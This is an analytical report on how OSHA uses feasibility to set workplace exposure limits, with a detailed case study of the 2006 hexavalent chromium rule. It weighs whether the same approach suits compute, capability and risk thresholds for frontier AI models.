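# Feasibility and cost in safety limits: OSHA exposure limits and thresholds for frontier AI

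## How OSHA sets exposure limits, and what AI thresholds are

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes and enforces workplace safety rules. These include permissible exposure limits (PELs), which are legally binding limits on how much of a substance a worker may breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour day. Congress told OSHA to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", so OSHA can set a PEL at a level where it expects some workers to fall ill. Governments and AI companies now have to choose thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These thresholds specify how much computation may go into training a model, or how dangerous its abilities may become, before the developer has to stop or take precautions. The question is whether OSHA's way of setting exposure limits is a sound way to set these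 thresholds.

An exposure limit is a maximum, so a higher limit protects workers less. For 1,3-butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, OSHA set a limit of 1 part per million (ppm) of air. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute that advises OSHA, had recommended 6 parts per billion, according to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the Harvard Law Review. The legal limit is thus about 170 times the recommended one. A higher threshold for training computation is also less protective, because it exempts more AI models.

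### What the 1970 Act asks for

OSHA's mandate comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 6(b)(5), reprinted in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, covers toxic materials and harmful physical agents. It requires the Secretary of Labor, who delegates the task to OSHA, to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health or functional capacity," even one regularly exposed to the hazard for a whole working life. The Secretary must also use the best available evidence.

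Congress added the feasibility clause as a restraint, according to the history the U.S. Supreme Court traced in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case. The House committee's bill had no such clause. Senator Javits added "feasibly" to the Senate version because the House text might be read as requiring absolute safety. Senator Dominick still feared that the bill, taken literally, could "close every business in this nation". The compromise kept the goal of protecting every employee, narrowed it to "material" impairment, and made feasibility the limit on how far OSHA must go.

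To issue a standard, OSHA publishes a proposal, takes comments, and holds a public hearing if anyone asks for one. Opponents then have about 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which must accept OSHA's findings if "substantial evidence" in the record supports them. Industry groups and unions have both brought such challenges, and the resulting court decisions now largely define what "feasible" means in practice.

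### The finding of significant risk

In the 1970s, if nobody had demonstrated a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, OSHA assumed that none existed and set the lowest feasible limit. Under this policy, it cut the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical and fuel ingredient that causes leukemia at high exposures, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case.

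Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before OSHA lowers a limit, it must find that workers face a significant risk and that the change would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant. He added that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could lean toward overprotection where reputable science supported it. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion.

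The illustration nevertheless became OSHA's working benchmark. *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA's request for public comment on its whole approach, explains that the agency treats one excess death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. OSHA regards lower risks as potentially significant too, and suggested in its formaldehyde rule that a risk near six in a million could qualify.

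In the benzene case, an industry witness calculated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, with a workforce of constant size, that comes to 15 deaths, or one in 2,000. The industry's own upper estimate was within a factor of two of the figure OSHA later adopted as its benchmark. OSHA lost the case because it had declined to rely on any such estimate and had made no finding of its own about the risk at 10 ppm.

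A finding of significant risk lets OSHA act, and the agency must then set the limit as low as is feasible, which can still leave a significant risk. The risk that remains when every employer complies fully is called residual risk. At OSHA's 1992 cadmium limit, its risk assessment predicted between 3 and 15 excess lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years, though the agency expected medical surveillance and other measures to lower the true figure. At 1 ppm of butadiene, the prediction was between 1.3 and 8.1 excess cancer deaths.

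### The two feasibility tests

Feasibility has a technological and an economic side. The tests for both come from the D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the Lead case, in which unions challenged OSHA's lead standard as too weak and employers challenged it as too strict.

A limit is technologically feasible if a typical firm will be able to meet it in most of its operations with engineering and work-practice controls. Engineering controls are mechanical, such as ventilation or an enclosure around a machine. Work-practice controls depend on what employees do, such as keeping lids on containers or vacuuming instead of sweeping. The technology need not be in use yet, as long as someone has conceived it and firms could refine and install it before the standard's deadlines. If there is good evidence that companies could meet a limit by acting vigorously and in good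 faith, OSHA "can require industry to meet PELs never attained anywhere", in the court's words as OSHA quotes them.

To establish that a standard is economically feasible, OSHA must estimate the costs of compliance and show a reasonable likelihood that they will not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure. A standard can be feasible even if it puts some marginal firms out of business. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1980) summary of the ruling, however, it may not bankrupt a substantial number of them.

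OSHA uses a screening test for economic feasibility. If compliance would cost an industry less than 1% of its revenues and less than 10% of its profits, the agency presumes that the limit is economically feasible. For butadiene, the costs never exceeded 0.44% of revenues, and OSHA did little further analysis. If an industry's costs exceed either threshold, OSHA examines whether firms could raise prices and whether the cost is larger than the financial fluctuations the industry has already been through. OSHA can still find the limit feasible, as it did for several industries under the 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium.

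The Harvard note examined four OSHA standards (cadmium, butadiene, chromium and crystalline silica) and found that in all four, technological feasibility, rather than cost, kept OSHA from setting a lower limit.

OSHA requires employers to install all feasible engineering and work-practice controls before they turn to respirators. This is because workers rarely wear respirators properly, and because respirators fit some faces badly, hamper breathing and vision, and shift the burden of protection from the employer to the employee. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* points out that when the agency works out the lowest feasible exposure, it also leaves out any level that most operations could reach only with respirators. For this reason it chose a silica limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air (µg/m³) over 25, though it estimated that the lower limit would have prevented another 295 deaths a year.

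Yet OSHA's standards rely on respirators. Under the cadmium rule, employers in the dustiest processes must reduce cadmium in the air to 15 or 50 µg/m³, and their workers then wear respirators to bring their exposure down to the legal limit of 5. The note concludes that either OSHA is ignoring a feasible technology or it has far more freedom to interpret "feasible" than the courts have acknowledged. The second seems closer to the truth. There are decent reasons not to use respirators as the main protection, but in the silica rule OSHA never weighed the harm from wearing them against the deaths they would prevent, so its cutoff rests on a preference it did not test.

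The need for proof also raises limits. OSHA learns what is feasible from worksite visits and surveys of firms, which mostly show what firms already do. So the lowest feasible level is very likely below the lowest level OSHA can defend in court, and a union that wants a stricter limit will seldom have better data.

The courts have also made it harder for OSHA to prove that a limit is justified. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its list of exposure limits in a single rule, lowering 212 limits and adding 164 new ones. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the entire rule in 1992, although the challengers had contested only 23 of the limits. It held that OSHA had not quantified the risk from individual substances and had grouped industries together without showing that the group's average fairly represented each of them. Since then, OSHA has worked slowly, one substance at a time.

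### Why this is not cost-benefit analysis

The Cotton Dust case settled that OSHA does not set exposure limits by weighing workers' health against employers' costs and picking a point in between, although this is a common misreading.

Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which in its worst form is irreversible and severely disabling. OSHA's 1978 standard set limits of 200 µg/m³ for yarn manufacturing, 750 for weaving and 500 for other processes, at an estimated cost to industry of $656.5 million. The manufacturers argued that the Act required a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to three. Justice Brennan wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done". The Court held that Congress had already struck the balance by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that make the protection unachievable,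 and that OSHA could not strike a different one. Brennan explained that if cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 µg/m³ and feasibility analysis supported 500, the Act would require 500. He added that when Congress wants an agency to compare costs with benefits, it writes that into the statute, as it did for flood control in 1936.

The limit for yarn mills is an example of this rule. At the 500 µg/m³ that industry proposed, OSHA expected a quarter of the workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis. At 200 it expected 13%. The textile workers' union wanted 100, but OSHA refused because that was not within the "technological capabilities of the industry", rather than because it had decided that further protection would be poor value. It set the limit at 200, which it believed was the best the mills could do.

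Cost therefore matters only when it is more than an industry can bear. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, an expensive limit with a modest benefit can stand if the industry is able to bear the cost, but even a limit that would save many lives at a low cost per life can fail if the industry is financially fragile.

How far OSHA may consider costs is not fully settled. The Court noted that the Act's requirement of "reasonably necessary or appropriate" standards might stop OSHA from demanding five respirators where one would work as well. In a later case about water pollution, *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper*, Justice Scalia said Cotton Dust held only that the Act does not require cost-benefit analysis, which leaves open whether OSHA may use it. The Harvard note takes this as a hint that the Court might now allow OSHA to consider costs more widely. That reading is hard to reconcile with the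 1981 opinion, which calls any different balance inconsistent with the statute.

### Who gives the health-based advice

Critics usually compare OSHA's limits with those of two other bodies. NIOSH, which the 1970 Act created, recommends limits to OSHA. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organization, publishes threshold limit values, which aim to protect nearly all workers. Both sets are health-based limits, meaning that experts recommend them on health evidence and that they are not binding unless a regulator adopts them. The comparison with NIOSH's limits is slightly inexact because its averages can cover a workday of up to ten hours, while OSHA's cover eight.

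ACGIH does not consider technical or economic feasibility when it sets its exposure limits, but NIOSH sometimes has. In 1974, NIOSH advised setting the limit for cotton dust at "the lowest level feasible", and in any case below 200 µg/m³.

NIOSH based its recommended limit for benzene partly on what instruments could measure. It recommended 1 ppm in October 1976, and its representatives later testified that they had first used this figure for vinyl chloride because it was about the lowest concentration that relatively simple instruments could detect. They also wanted the limit to be above the level of benzene in ordinary air, which is as high as 0.5 ppm in some places. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that NIOSH had not evaluated feasibility when it chose the number. On that testimony, NIOSH had not calculated the dose at which leukemia becomes rare either. For butadiene, by contrast, NIOSH recommended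 a level far below anything OSHA thought industry could reach, so the basis of each "health-based" figure has to be checked separately.

The health-based figure is not always the lower one. When OSHA first adopted a benzene limit in 1971, it chose the 10 ppm limit of the American National Standards Institute, which publishes consensus standards, over ACGIH's less strict health-based limit of 25 ppm.

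The Act gave OSHA two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure, and the agency took over about 400 limits derived from ACGIH's 1968 list. Most of OSHA's limits therefore began as health-based advice. OSHA acknowledges that, with few exceptions, they have not changed since, that they largely reflect acute effects, and that newer evidence often shows them to be too lax. Of roughly 470 substances with a limit, only about 30 have a comprehensive standard of the kind that goes through the feasibility tests. For the rest, a gap between the legal limit and current health advice mostly reflects the limit's age, so only the comprehensive standards can show how considering feasibility affects a limit.

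### The action level

Some PELs come with an action level, a lower concentration at which an employer must start monitoring the air and offering medical examinations. Section 6(b)(7) of the Act provides for both duties.

OSHA's original benzene proposal would have imposed these duties wherever any benzene was present. Since traces of benzene are everywhere, NIOSH and the President's Council on Wage and Price Stability suggested a cutoff, and OSHA chose 0.5 ppm, half the proposed limit. An employer who measured less than that had nothing more to do unless the company's practices changed. Between 0.5 and 1 ppm, the employer had to measure exposure every quarter and provide medical examinations twice a year. Above 1 ppm, the employer also had to measure every month and change the plant or work practices until exposure fell.

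Feasibility had little to do with the cutoff, since OSHA's consultant had found the standard feasible without one. NIOSH's witnesses called the cutoff a practical decision, because exposure below 0.5 ppm was unlikely ever to rise above 1 ppm. The plurality in the Benzene case added that OSHA had mainly judged the benefits of examining workers exposed below the cutoff too small to justify the cost. OSHA thus used something close to cost-benefit reasoning to set the action level, although it was not supposed to use such reasoning to set the exposure limit.

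Stevens thought monitoring below the limit would also help the agency check the assumptions behind the PEL and provide evidence for lowering it if it was initially too high. Such monitoring would also identify unusually susceptible workers before they suffered permanent damage.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The terms for AI thresholds are much newer than OSHA's terms for exposure limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the thresholds now in use or under discussion by whether they measure training compute, model capabilities or risk.

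Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a compute threshold is set in that unit. Developers can measure compute fairly easily and forecast it before training begins. Its connection to harm is indirect: more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. The three researchers call it a "very imperfect proxy" and would use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny and some precautionary security, but not to decide whether a model may go ahead. Legislators in the US and Europe have mostly used it as this kind of filter.

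A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a terrorist working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers look for such abilities with structured tests called model evaluations. Capability is a closer proxy for harm than compute is, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues see capability thresholds as the key trigger for extra safety measures, and by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on them.

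A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a threshold might be that a model must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. In principle, risk is the right quantity to limit, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. A company also has a reason to underestimate the risk if its permission to proceed depends on the estimate.

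They advise using the risk threshold mainly indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which describe how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable amount. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions.

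Cost enters at the start of this procedure, because setting an acceptable level of risk means deciding how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how to treat uncertainty, and how much the cost of safety measures should count. For workplace chemicals, Congress addressed the question of cost in 1970 by using the word "feasible" in the law.

### Ceilings and triggers

A threshold in any unit can also be either a ceiling, which nobody may exceed, or a trigger, which a firm may cross if it takes on further duties. OSHA's PEL is a ceiling on average exposure, and its action level is a trigger. Industrial hygienists use "ceiling" more narrowly, for a concentration that a worker must not be exposed to even briefly, but the rest of this report uses the broader sense.

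A compute threshold can be a trigger or a ceiling. It is a trigger when used as an initial filter to select models for examination, and it would be a ceiling if a law forbade training above it. If the threshold is set too high, dangerous models go unexamined under a trigger and can be built legally under a ceiling.

Capability thresholds are harder to classify because they usually work as both triggers and ceilings. Crossing one triggers a need for adequate safeguards, and the developer may go on with the model only once they are in place. For risk thresholds, many industries set an upper limit that no activity may exceed and a lower one above which operators must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The ALARP test takes cost into account for risks between the two limits.

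## The hexavalent chromium limit of 2006

Hexavalent chromium is a form of the metal chromium that workers inhale as mist, dust or fume when they weld stainless steel, plate metal parts or spray anti-corrosion paint. It causes lung cancer and asthma, and it damages the skin and the lining of the nose. OSHA's first limit, adopted in 1971, was 52 µg/m³, which industry had followed since 1943 to prevent nasal irritation. In October 2004, after a court had lost patience with its delays, OSHA proposed a limit of 1 µg/m³. The final rule of February 2006 set the limit at 5 µg/m³. OSHA published estimates of risk, cost and respirator use for both figures, so readers can trace why it chose a higher limit than it had proposed.

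### What the health evidence called for

OSHA examined more than 40 studies, according to *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA* (2009), the Third Circuit appeals court's ruling on the rule. It based its risk estimates on two that tracked workers at chromate plants over several decades. In both, lung cancer deaths rose with cumulative exposure. OSHA fitted a linear model, in which excess risk grows in proportion to exposure, and took the lower and upper estimates from the two studies. It also tried models with a safe threshold, but they fitted the data no better.

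At the old limit of 52 µg/m³, the model predicted 101 to 351 excess lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life. At the final limit of 5 µg/m³ it predicted 10 to 45, which OSHA called "still clearly significant", and at 1 µg/m³ it predicted 2.1 to 9.1. Even the low estimate for the final limit is ten times OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers. The Department of Labor's *Public Citizen Health Research Group Brief* (2007), its defense of the rule in court, acknowledges that the workers in both studies had breathed highly soluble chromium compounds, which OSHA considers the least carcinogenic kind, so the true risk may be higher for some workers.

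At the time, NIOSH recommended a limit of 1 µg/m³, the same as OSHA's proposal. It lowered its recommendation to 0.2 in 2013. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wanted 0.25, and its *Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Hexavalent Chromium Rule* argued that the record showed this limit to be both justified on health grounds and feasible. Scaling down OSHA's estimates for 1 µg/m³ in proportion gives between 0.5 and 2.3 deaths per 1,000 workers at a limit of 0.25, and between 0.4 and 1.8 at 0.2. Both limits would therefore bring the risk close to OSHA's own benchmark. The final limit is 20 times the one Public Citizen wanted and 25 times the one NIOSH now recommends.

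OSHA's 2006 limit was stricter than one of the two standard health-based benchmarks. ACGIH then recommended limits of 50 µg/m³ for soluble compounds and 10 µg/m³ for insoluble ones.

The new limit was still a large improvement. The Department of Labor estimated that it would prevent 40 to 145 lung cancer deaths a year among about 558,000 exposed workers.

### Why OSHA stopped at 5

OSHA concluded that a limit of 1 µg/m³ failed its feasibility tests, or that the agency could not prove the limit passed them, for groups employing 312,169 of the 558,431 exposed workers (56%).

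Welders made up 270,000 of them. OSHA found that two kinds of work on stainless steel often could not meet a limit of 1 µg/m³. Ventilation and changes in working methods could not bring exposure down that far in almost a third of operations using shielded metal arc welding, the most common process, or in 60% of confined-space operations in general industry. Other welding could meet the limit in isolation, but welders change processes and metals within a single shift and also breathe fumes from colleagues working nearby. OSHA decided that employers and inspectors could not separate out the welding that could comply, so it treated 1 µg/m³ as infeasible for all welding.

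Another 33,400 workers were in electroplating job shops, small businesses that coat parts for other companies. For these shops, the obstacle was cost. Complying with a limit of 1 µg/m³ would have taken 2.7% of their revenues and 65% of their profits, compared with 1.24% and 30% at 5 µg/m³. OSHA had never found a health standard feasible for an industry that would have to spend such a large share of its revenues. The shops had been raising prices by about 1.6% a year. To stay profitable, they would have needed an increase of more than 4%, and OSHA could not show that their customers would pay it.

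*OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, the Harvard Law Review note, attributes the final limit to technological feasibility. That is broadly right, because of the welders, but it understates the role of cost. Leaving out the job shops, OSHA considered 1 µg/m³ technologically infeasible or unproven for groups that employed almost exactly half of the exposed workers. The government's lawyers defended the rule by pointing to a majority of exposed workers, and they needed the cost finding for the job shops to reach that majority.

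Technology and cost are also harder to separate than the two tests suggest. OSHA had identified enclosures and ventilation that could generally reduce exposure to 1 µg/m³ for the few hundred workers who made chromium pigments, catalysts and dyes. It still declined to call that limit feasible for them, partly because the ventilation could remove too much of the powdered product and partly because some older buildings had no room for the enclosures. Both problems would make the equipment expensive to use, but OSHA counted them under technology.

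OSHA's respirator figures show how much its findings on feasibility depended on the way it grouped workers. Under a limit of 5 µg/m³, 3.5% of exposed workers would have to wear respirators, compared with 9.5% under a limit of 1 µg/m³. More than nine in ten workers could therefore have worked under the stricter limit without a respirator, yet OSHA placed more than half of the workforce in groups for which that limit was infeasible. The stricter limit would have put about 33,500 more people in respirators. The Department of Labor described this as a 63% increase, but the increase is about 170%, and 63% is the share of the new total that the additional wearers would have made up.

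OSHA also did not establish that 5 µg/m³ was the lowest level that industry could reach. It had received no data on limits between 1 and 5, and it told the court that finding the lowest feasible level for each industry would take so much work that it could jeopardize this rule and others. Under OSHA's own model, a limit of 2.5 would have halved the remaining risk. OSHA made 2.5 the action level and expected some employers to go below it to avoid the costs of monitoring and medical examinations. The limit of 5 is best understood as the strictest limit that OSHA had analyzed and could defend.

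### The exception for aircraft painters

Aerospace painting could not meet even the 5 µg/m³ limit through ventilation and working methods alone. About two-thirds of this work involves whole aircraft or parts too big for a ventilated booth. Large surfaces interrupt the flow of air, and painters have little room to move out of the spray. OSHA let employers in this trade use ventilation and working methods to reach only 25 µg/m³, and the painters wear respirators that bring their exposure down to 5.

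The exception sets separate limits for how much chromium may be in the air and how much a worker may breathe, which OSHA usually treats as one limit. This way, a few difficult operations need not hold up the limit for everybody else. OSHA had used the same approach on a larger scale in 1992, for the dustiest cadmium processes.

OSHA could in principle have done the same for stainless steel welding and set the general limit at 1. That exception would have been very large, because welders were nearly half of the exposed workforce and OSHA did not think it could tell the different kinds of welding apart. OSHA also found that letting the job shops use respirators would not have reduced their costs by much. The difficulty of administering the rule and its cost to small firms were reasonable grounds for hesitation, but they do not show that the additional protection was impossible to provide.

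### The Third Circuit's ruling

Public Citizen and the United Steelworkers union challenged the rule as too weak. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, argued that the rule should not cover their plants. The Third Circuit rejected nearly all of both challenges in February 2009.

Most of the dispute over the limit was about how to count the workers in operations where 1 µg/m³ was infeasible. The challengers accepted OSHA's risk estimates. They pointed out that only 22.3% of stainless steel welders, and 29% of those using the shielded metal arc process, would need respirators at 1 µg/m³, so most welding could comply most of the time. They counted at most 107,380 workers in infeasible operations, or 19% of the total, while OSHA counted 56%. Nearly all of the difference comes from 203,000 welders who did not use the shielded metal arc process on stainless steel.

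The court replied that if a limit counted as feasible whenever most workers could go without respirators, an employer could leave 49% of its workers in them and have no duty to clean the air further. This is a fair objection to using the challengers' test to decide what employers must do. It is a weaker objection to a lower limit, because at 1 µg/m³ employers would still have had a separate duty to install other controls before turning to respirators.

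The challengers also asked why OSHA could accept respirators for aircraft painters but not for more workers under a stricter limit. The court called the argument illogical. In its view, OSHA had made an exception to a policy that benefits workers and did not have to explain why the exception was not larger.

They also failed to win lower limits for the industries that could meet them. OSHA answered that setting several limits would impose an "enormous evidentiary burden" on the agency and that many workplaces, and even individual employees, would fall under more than one. According to the government's brief, 82% of workers in jobs where 1 µg/m³ was feasible already had exposures below it. This makes the uniform limit look less harmful, but the other 18% went without protection that their employers could have provided.

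The Third Circuit consistently treated the choice of a limit as a policy judgment, which it would uphold if OSHA had reasonably based it on the record. OSHA therefore won without having to prove that a limit of 1 µg/m³ was impossible.

OSHA lost on a smaller issue, the rule for notifying workers of their monitoring results. The proposed rule would have required employers to tell workers about all their results, as every earlier OSHA standard with monitoring had done. The final rule required notice only when exposure exceeded the limit, and OSHA had given no reason for the change. The court sent that provision back, and in 2010 OSHA restored the requirement to tell workers about all results.

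### Respirators as a policy choice

The Harvard note objects that, in the chromium rule, OSHA never explained why respirators were feasible for 3.5% of workers but not for 9.5%. More generally, *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that the agency has "cloaked a policy preference in the guise of what is 'technologically feasible.'"

Part of the argument is about the source of OSHA's test, which leaves out respirators. OSHA takes the test from the D.C. Circuit's Lead decision. There, employers had claimed that OSHA must prove its limit feasible in every workplace, because the rule forbade them to rely on respirators. The court answered that they could use respirators where other controls fell short, so OSHA needed to prove only that most operations could meet the limit without them. The court took the agency's ranking of controls as given. Elsewhere in the opinion, it asked only whether modern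 technology had conceived devices that could meet the limit and that industries could adopt, a description that includes respirators.

In 2009 the Third Circuit relied on OSHA's statement that respirators are useful only as a supplement or for short periods. The aircraft painters do not fit that view well, because respirators are a permanent part of how they comply.

OSHA gave no credit for the protection respirators provide when it chose its limit. Workers rarely wear respirators properly, so under a limit of 1 µg/m³ that depends on them, workers may still breathe in more than that. This is a reason to discount the protection rather than ignore it.

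The note instead proposes a "risk-risk" rule, which would count respirators as feasible when the deaths they would prevent outweigh the harm from wearing them. A rough calculation is possible for chromium. OSHA's estimate of the monetary benefits is about 50% higher at 1 µg/m³ than at 5. If deaths prevented rise in the same proportion, the stricter limit would have saved roughly 20 to 80 more lives a year and put 33,500 more people in respirators. Accidents and strain from the respirators would have to be severe to cancel out that benefit. OSHA might have shown that they were, but it never made the comparison.

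A regulator who sets an AI threshold by what is feasible would face a similar choice. Some safeguards for AI models are unreliable or easy to switch off, and the threshold could be very different depending on whether the regulator counts them. The regulator should openly defend that choice as a judgment about how far to trust the safeguards.

### Cadmium, butadiene and silica

The table compares the chromium limit with those for the three other substances the note examined. The residual risks are OSHA's own estimates. For the first three substances, they are for 45 years of exposure at the legal limit. The silica figure counts deaths per year, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

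| Substance and year of rule | OSHA limit | Health-based advice | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium, 1992 | 5 µg/m³ | NIOSH: as low as feasible, no figure | 3 to 15 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
| 1,3-butadiene, 1996 | 1 ppm | NIOSH: 0.006 ppm | 1.3 to 8.1 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 5 µg/m³ | NIOSH: 1 µg/m³ then, 0.2 since 2013 | 10 to 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers |
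| Crystalline silica, 2016 | 50 µg/m³ | NIOSH: 50 µg/m³; ACGIH: 25 µg/m³ | 295 deaths a year that a limit of 25 would have prevented |

The silica limit matches NIOSH's recommendation, so a feasibility-based limit can be as strict as the health advice. But the match doesn't prove the limit is safe, because ACGIH recommends a limit half as high, and OSHA itself expected that lower limit to save more lives.

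All these estimates also assume that employers comply. The free-market Mercatus Center's critique of the silica proposal, *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, objects that many businesses were already breaking the older, weaker limit.

In all four cases OSHA gave technological feasibility as its reason for going no lower, but the evidence for this is stronger in some cases than in others. For butadiene, unions had asked for 0.2 ppm, and *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* found no explanation of why OSHA rejected it. OSHA did say it was pleased that its limit matched the one industry and labor had agreed on earlier that year. That agreement may have influenced the 1 ppm limit as much as any engineering finding did. For cadmium, cost helped determine which industries got easier engineering targets, because OSHA 
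gave one to an industry if it expected compliance to consume 20% or more of the industry's profits. Cost therefore affected how much workers would have to rely on respirators, but not the limit itself.

### Is feasibility a defensible standard?

The chromium rule is also one of two case studies in an academic dispute over whether agencies should use feasibility analysis at all. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) concluded that the method leads to both too much and too little regulation, that it has no normative justification, and that governments should replace it with cost-benefit analysis.

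Masur and Posner argue that a feasibility standard requires any precaution an industry can afford, even one that costs far more than the harm it prevents, and rules out precautions that would close many plants, even when they would prevent far more harm than they cost. They see no reason to give plant closures so much weight. Workers who lose their jobs usually find others, they say, and closures are a poor measure of job losses. A feasibility test also leaves out what regulation costs consumers.

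OSHA estimated the costs and benefits of six possible chromium limits, although the law did not allow it to choose among them on that basis. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

| Limit (µg/m³) | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

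On the highest estimates of benefits, Masur and Posner are right that OSHA regulated too little. Net benefits would have been about $830 million at 1 µg/m³, against $623 million at the chosen limit of 5 µg/m³. On the lowest estimates, OSHA regulated too much, because the costs of every limit in the table exceed its benefits. The chromium rule could therefore support either criticism, depending on which benefit estimate is correct, and the estimates for the chosen limit differ by a factor of 25.

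In *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), Driesen reprints these figures to argue that cost-benefit analysis would have given OSHA even less guidance than feasibility did. For five of the six limits, costs fall inside the range of possible benefits. He concludes that OSHA could not have used any cost-benefit criterion to choose among those five.

Driesen's argument goes too far because it compares only the totals, while economists ask whether each further step is worth its extra cost. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.5 µg/m³ would have cost at least $444 million more and added at most $114 million in benefits, so the extra cost exceeds the extra benefits on every estimate in the table. Only preventing harms that OSHA could not price, such as asthma, might justify that step. But Driesen is right about the step OSHA had to decide on, from 5 to 1 µg/m³, which would have cost about $280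 million more and added between $17 million and $486 million in benefits. Masur and Posner themselves claim only that the best limit probably lies between 1 and 10 µg/m³.

Driesen argues that it matters morally who bears a cost. Suppose it takes $10 million to prevent one death from cancer. If a manufacturer recovers the money by adding $10 to the price of a million television sets, nobody is seriously hurt, and the regulator should act. If the same expense closes factories and puts 10,000 people out of work, it seriously harms those people, and that harm can be comparable to the harm from the pollution. In response to the objection that these workers can find new jobs, he cites studies in which people remained less happy even after they were back at work. He concludes that a regulator can reasonably demand as much protection as possible up to the point of widespread closures, though he claims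 only that this is one rational policy among several.

The job shops fit this argument well. A rule that took 65% of their profits would have concentrated its costs on identifiable firms and their employees. But at 5 µg/m³, the whole rule cost about $500 a year per exposed worker, spread over tens of thousands of workplaces.

Driesen's argument does not explain the result for welders. OSHA rejected a limit of 1 µg/m³ for them because too many would need respirators, not because welding firms would close, and his principle gives no reason to treat wearing a respirator like losing a job. He writes that OSHA found that any limit stricter than 5 µg/m³ would destroy at least one industry, and that his principle therefore pointed clearly to 5. But OSHA's economic finding covered only the 1 µg/m³ option and only 6% of the workers, and its stated concern was that the costs would alter the competitive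 structure of the job-shop trade.

Masur and Posner also complain that an agency can change the result by redrawing the boundaries of an industry. The dispute over whether 19% or 56% of workers were in infeasible operations supports them. Driesen answers that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. When a court reviewed a federal ban on asbestos products, for example, the cost per life saved was $2 million to $4 million for the industry as a whole, but $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone. He is right, but OSHA's feasibility findings still depend on how it draws those boundaries.

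Keating (2018) offers a different defense in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*. He argues that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person, when in fact some people profit from an activity and others are injured or killed by it. Serious physical harm takes away a person's basic ability to act and to lead an independent life, and few benefits add as much to anyone's life as such harm takes away. Keating concludes that society owes each person more protection than the sum of costs and benefits would support. A feasibility standard provides that protection by reducing significant risks as far as possible without endangering the activity.

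Keating expects a feasibility standard normally to be stricter than a cost-benefit standard. That was true for chromium on the low estimates. On the high estimates, cost-benefit analysis would have favored a limit of 1 µg/m³, and the feasibility standard gave workers less protection. Which standard was stricter therefore depends on the same uncertain figures.

His moral argument also applies unevenly. It is strong against an employer who saves money by not installing ventilation, because the employer keeps the savings and the worker gets the cancer. With respirators, much of the trade-off is within one person, since the welder who puts up with the mask also gets the lower risk of cancer. The fact that people are separate is then no reason to refuse the comparison, and Keating's view seems to favor the note's risk-risk rule. It is also hard to see how a limit that leaves a 1% to 4.5% risk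 of death meets a duty to protect each worker, when a mask could have lowered that risk.

### The respirator proposals of 2025 and 2026

OSHA is now revising its respirator rules, but the proposals, published in July 2025 as part of a wider deregulation program, would not change any exposure limit. One would let workers wear two of the lighter types of respirator without first having a medical evaluation: filtering facepieces, which are masks made of the filter material itself, and loose-fitting hoods or helmets with a powered air supply. OSHA (2026) describes sixteen others as concerning respirator requirements in the standards for particular substances. The list in *OSHA announces public hearings summer over 20 proposed rules*, by the employment law firm Littler, includes cadmium and butadiene but neither chromium nor silica.

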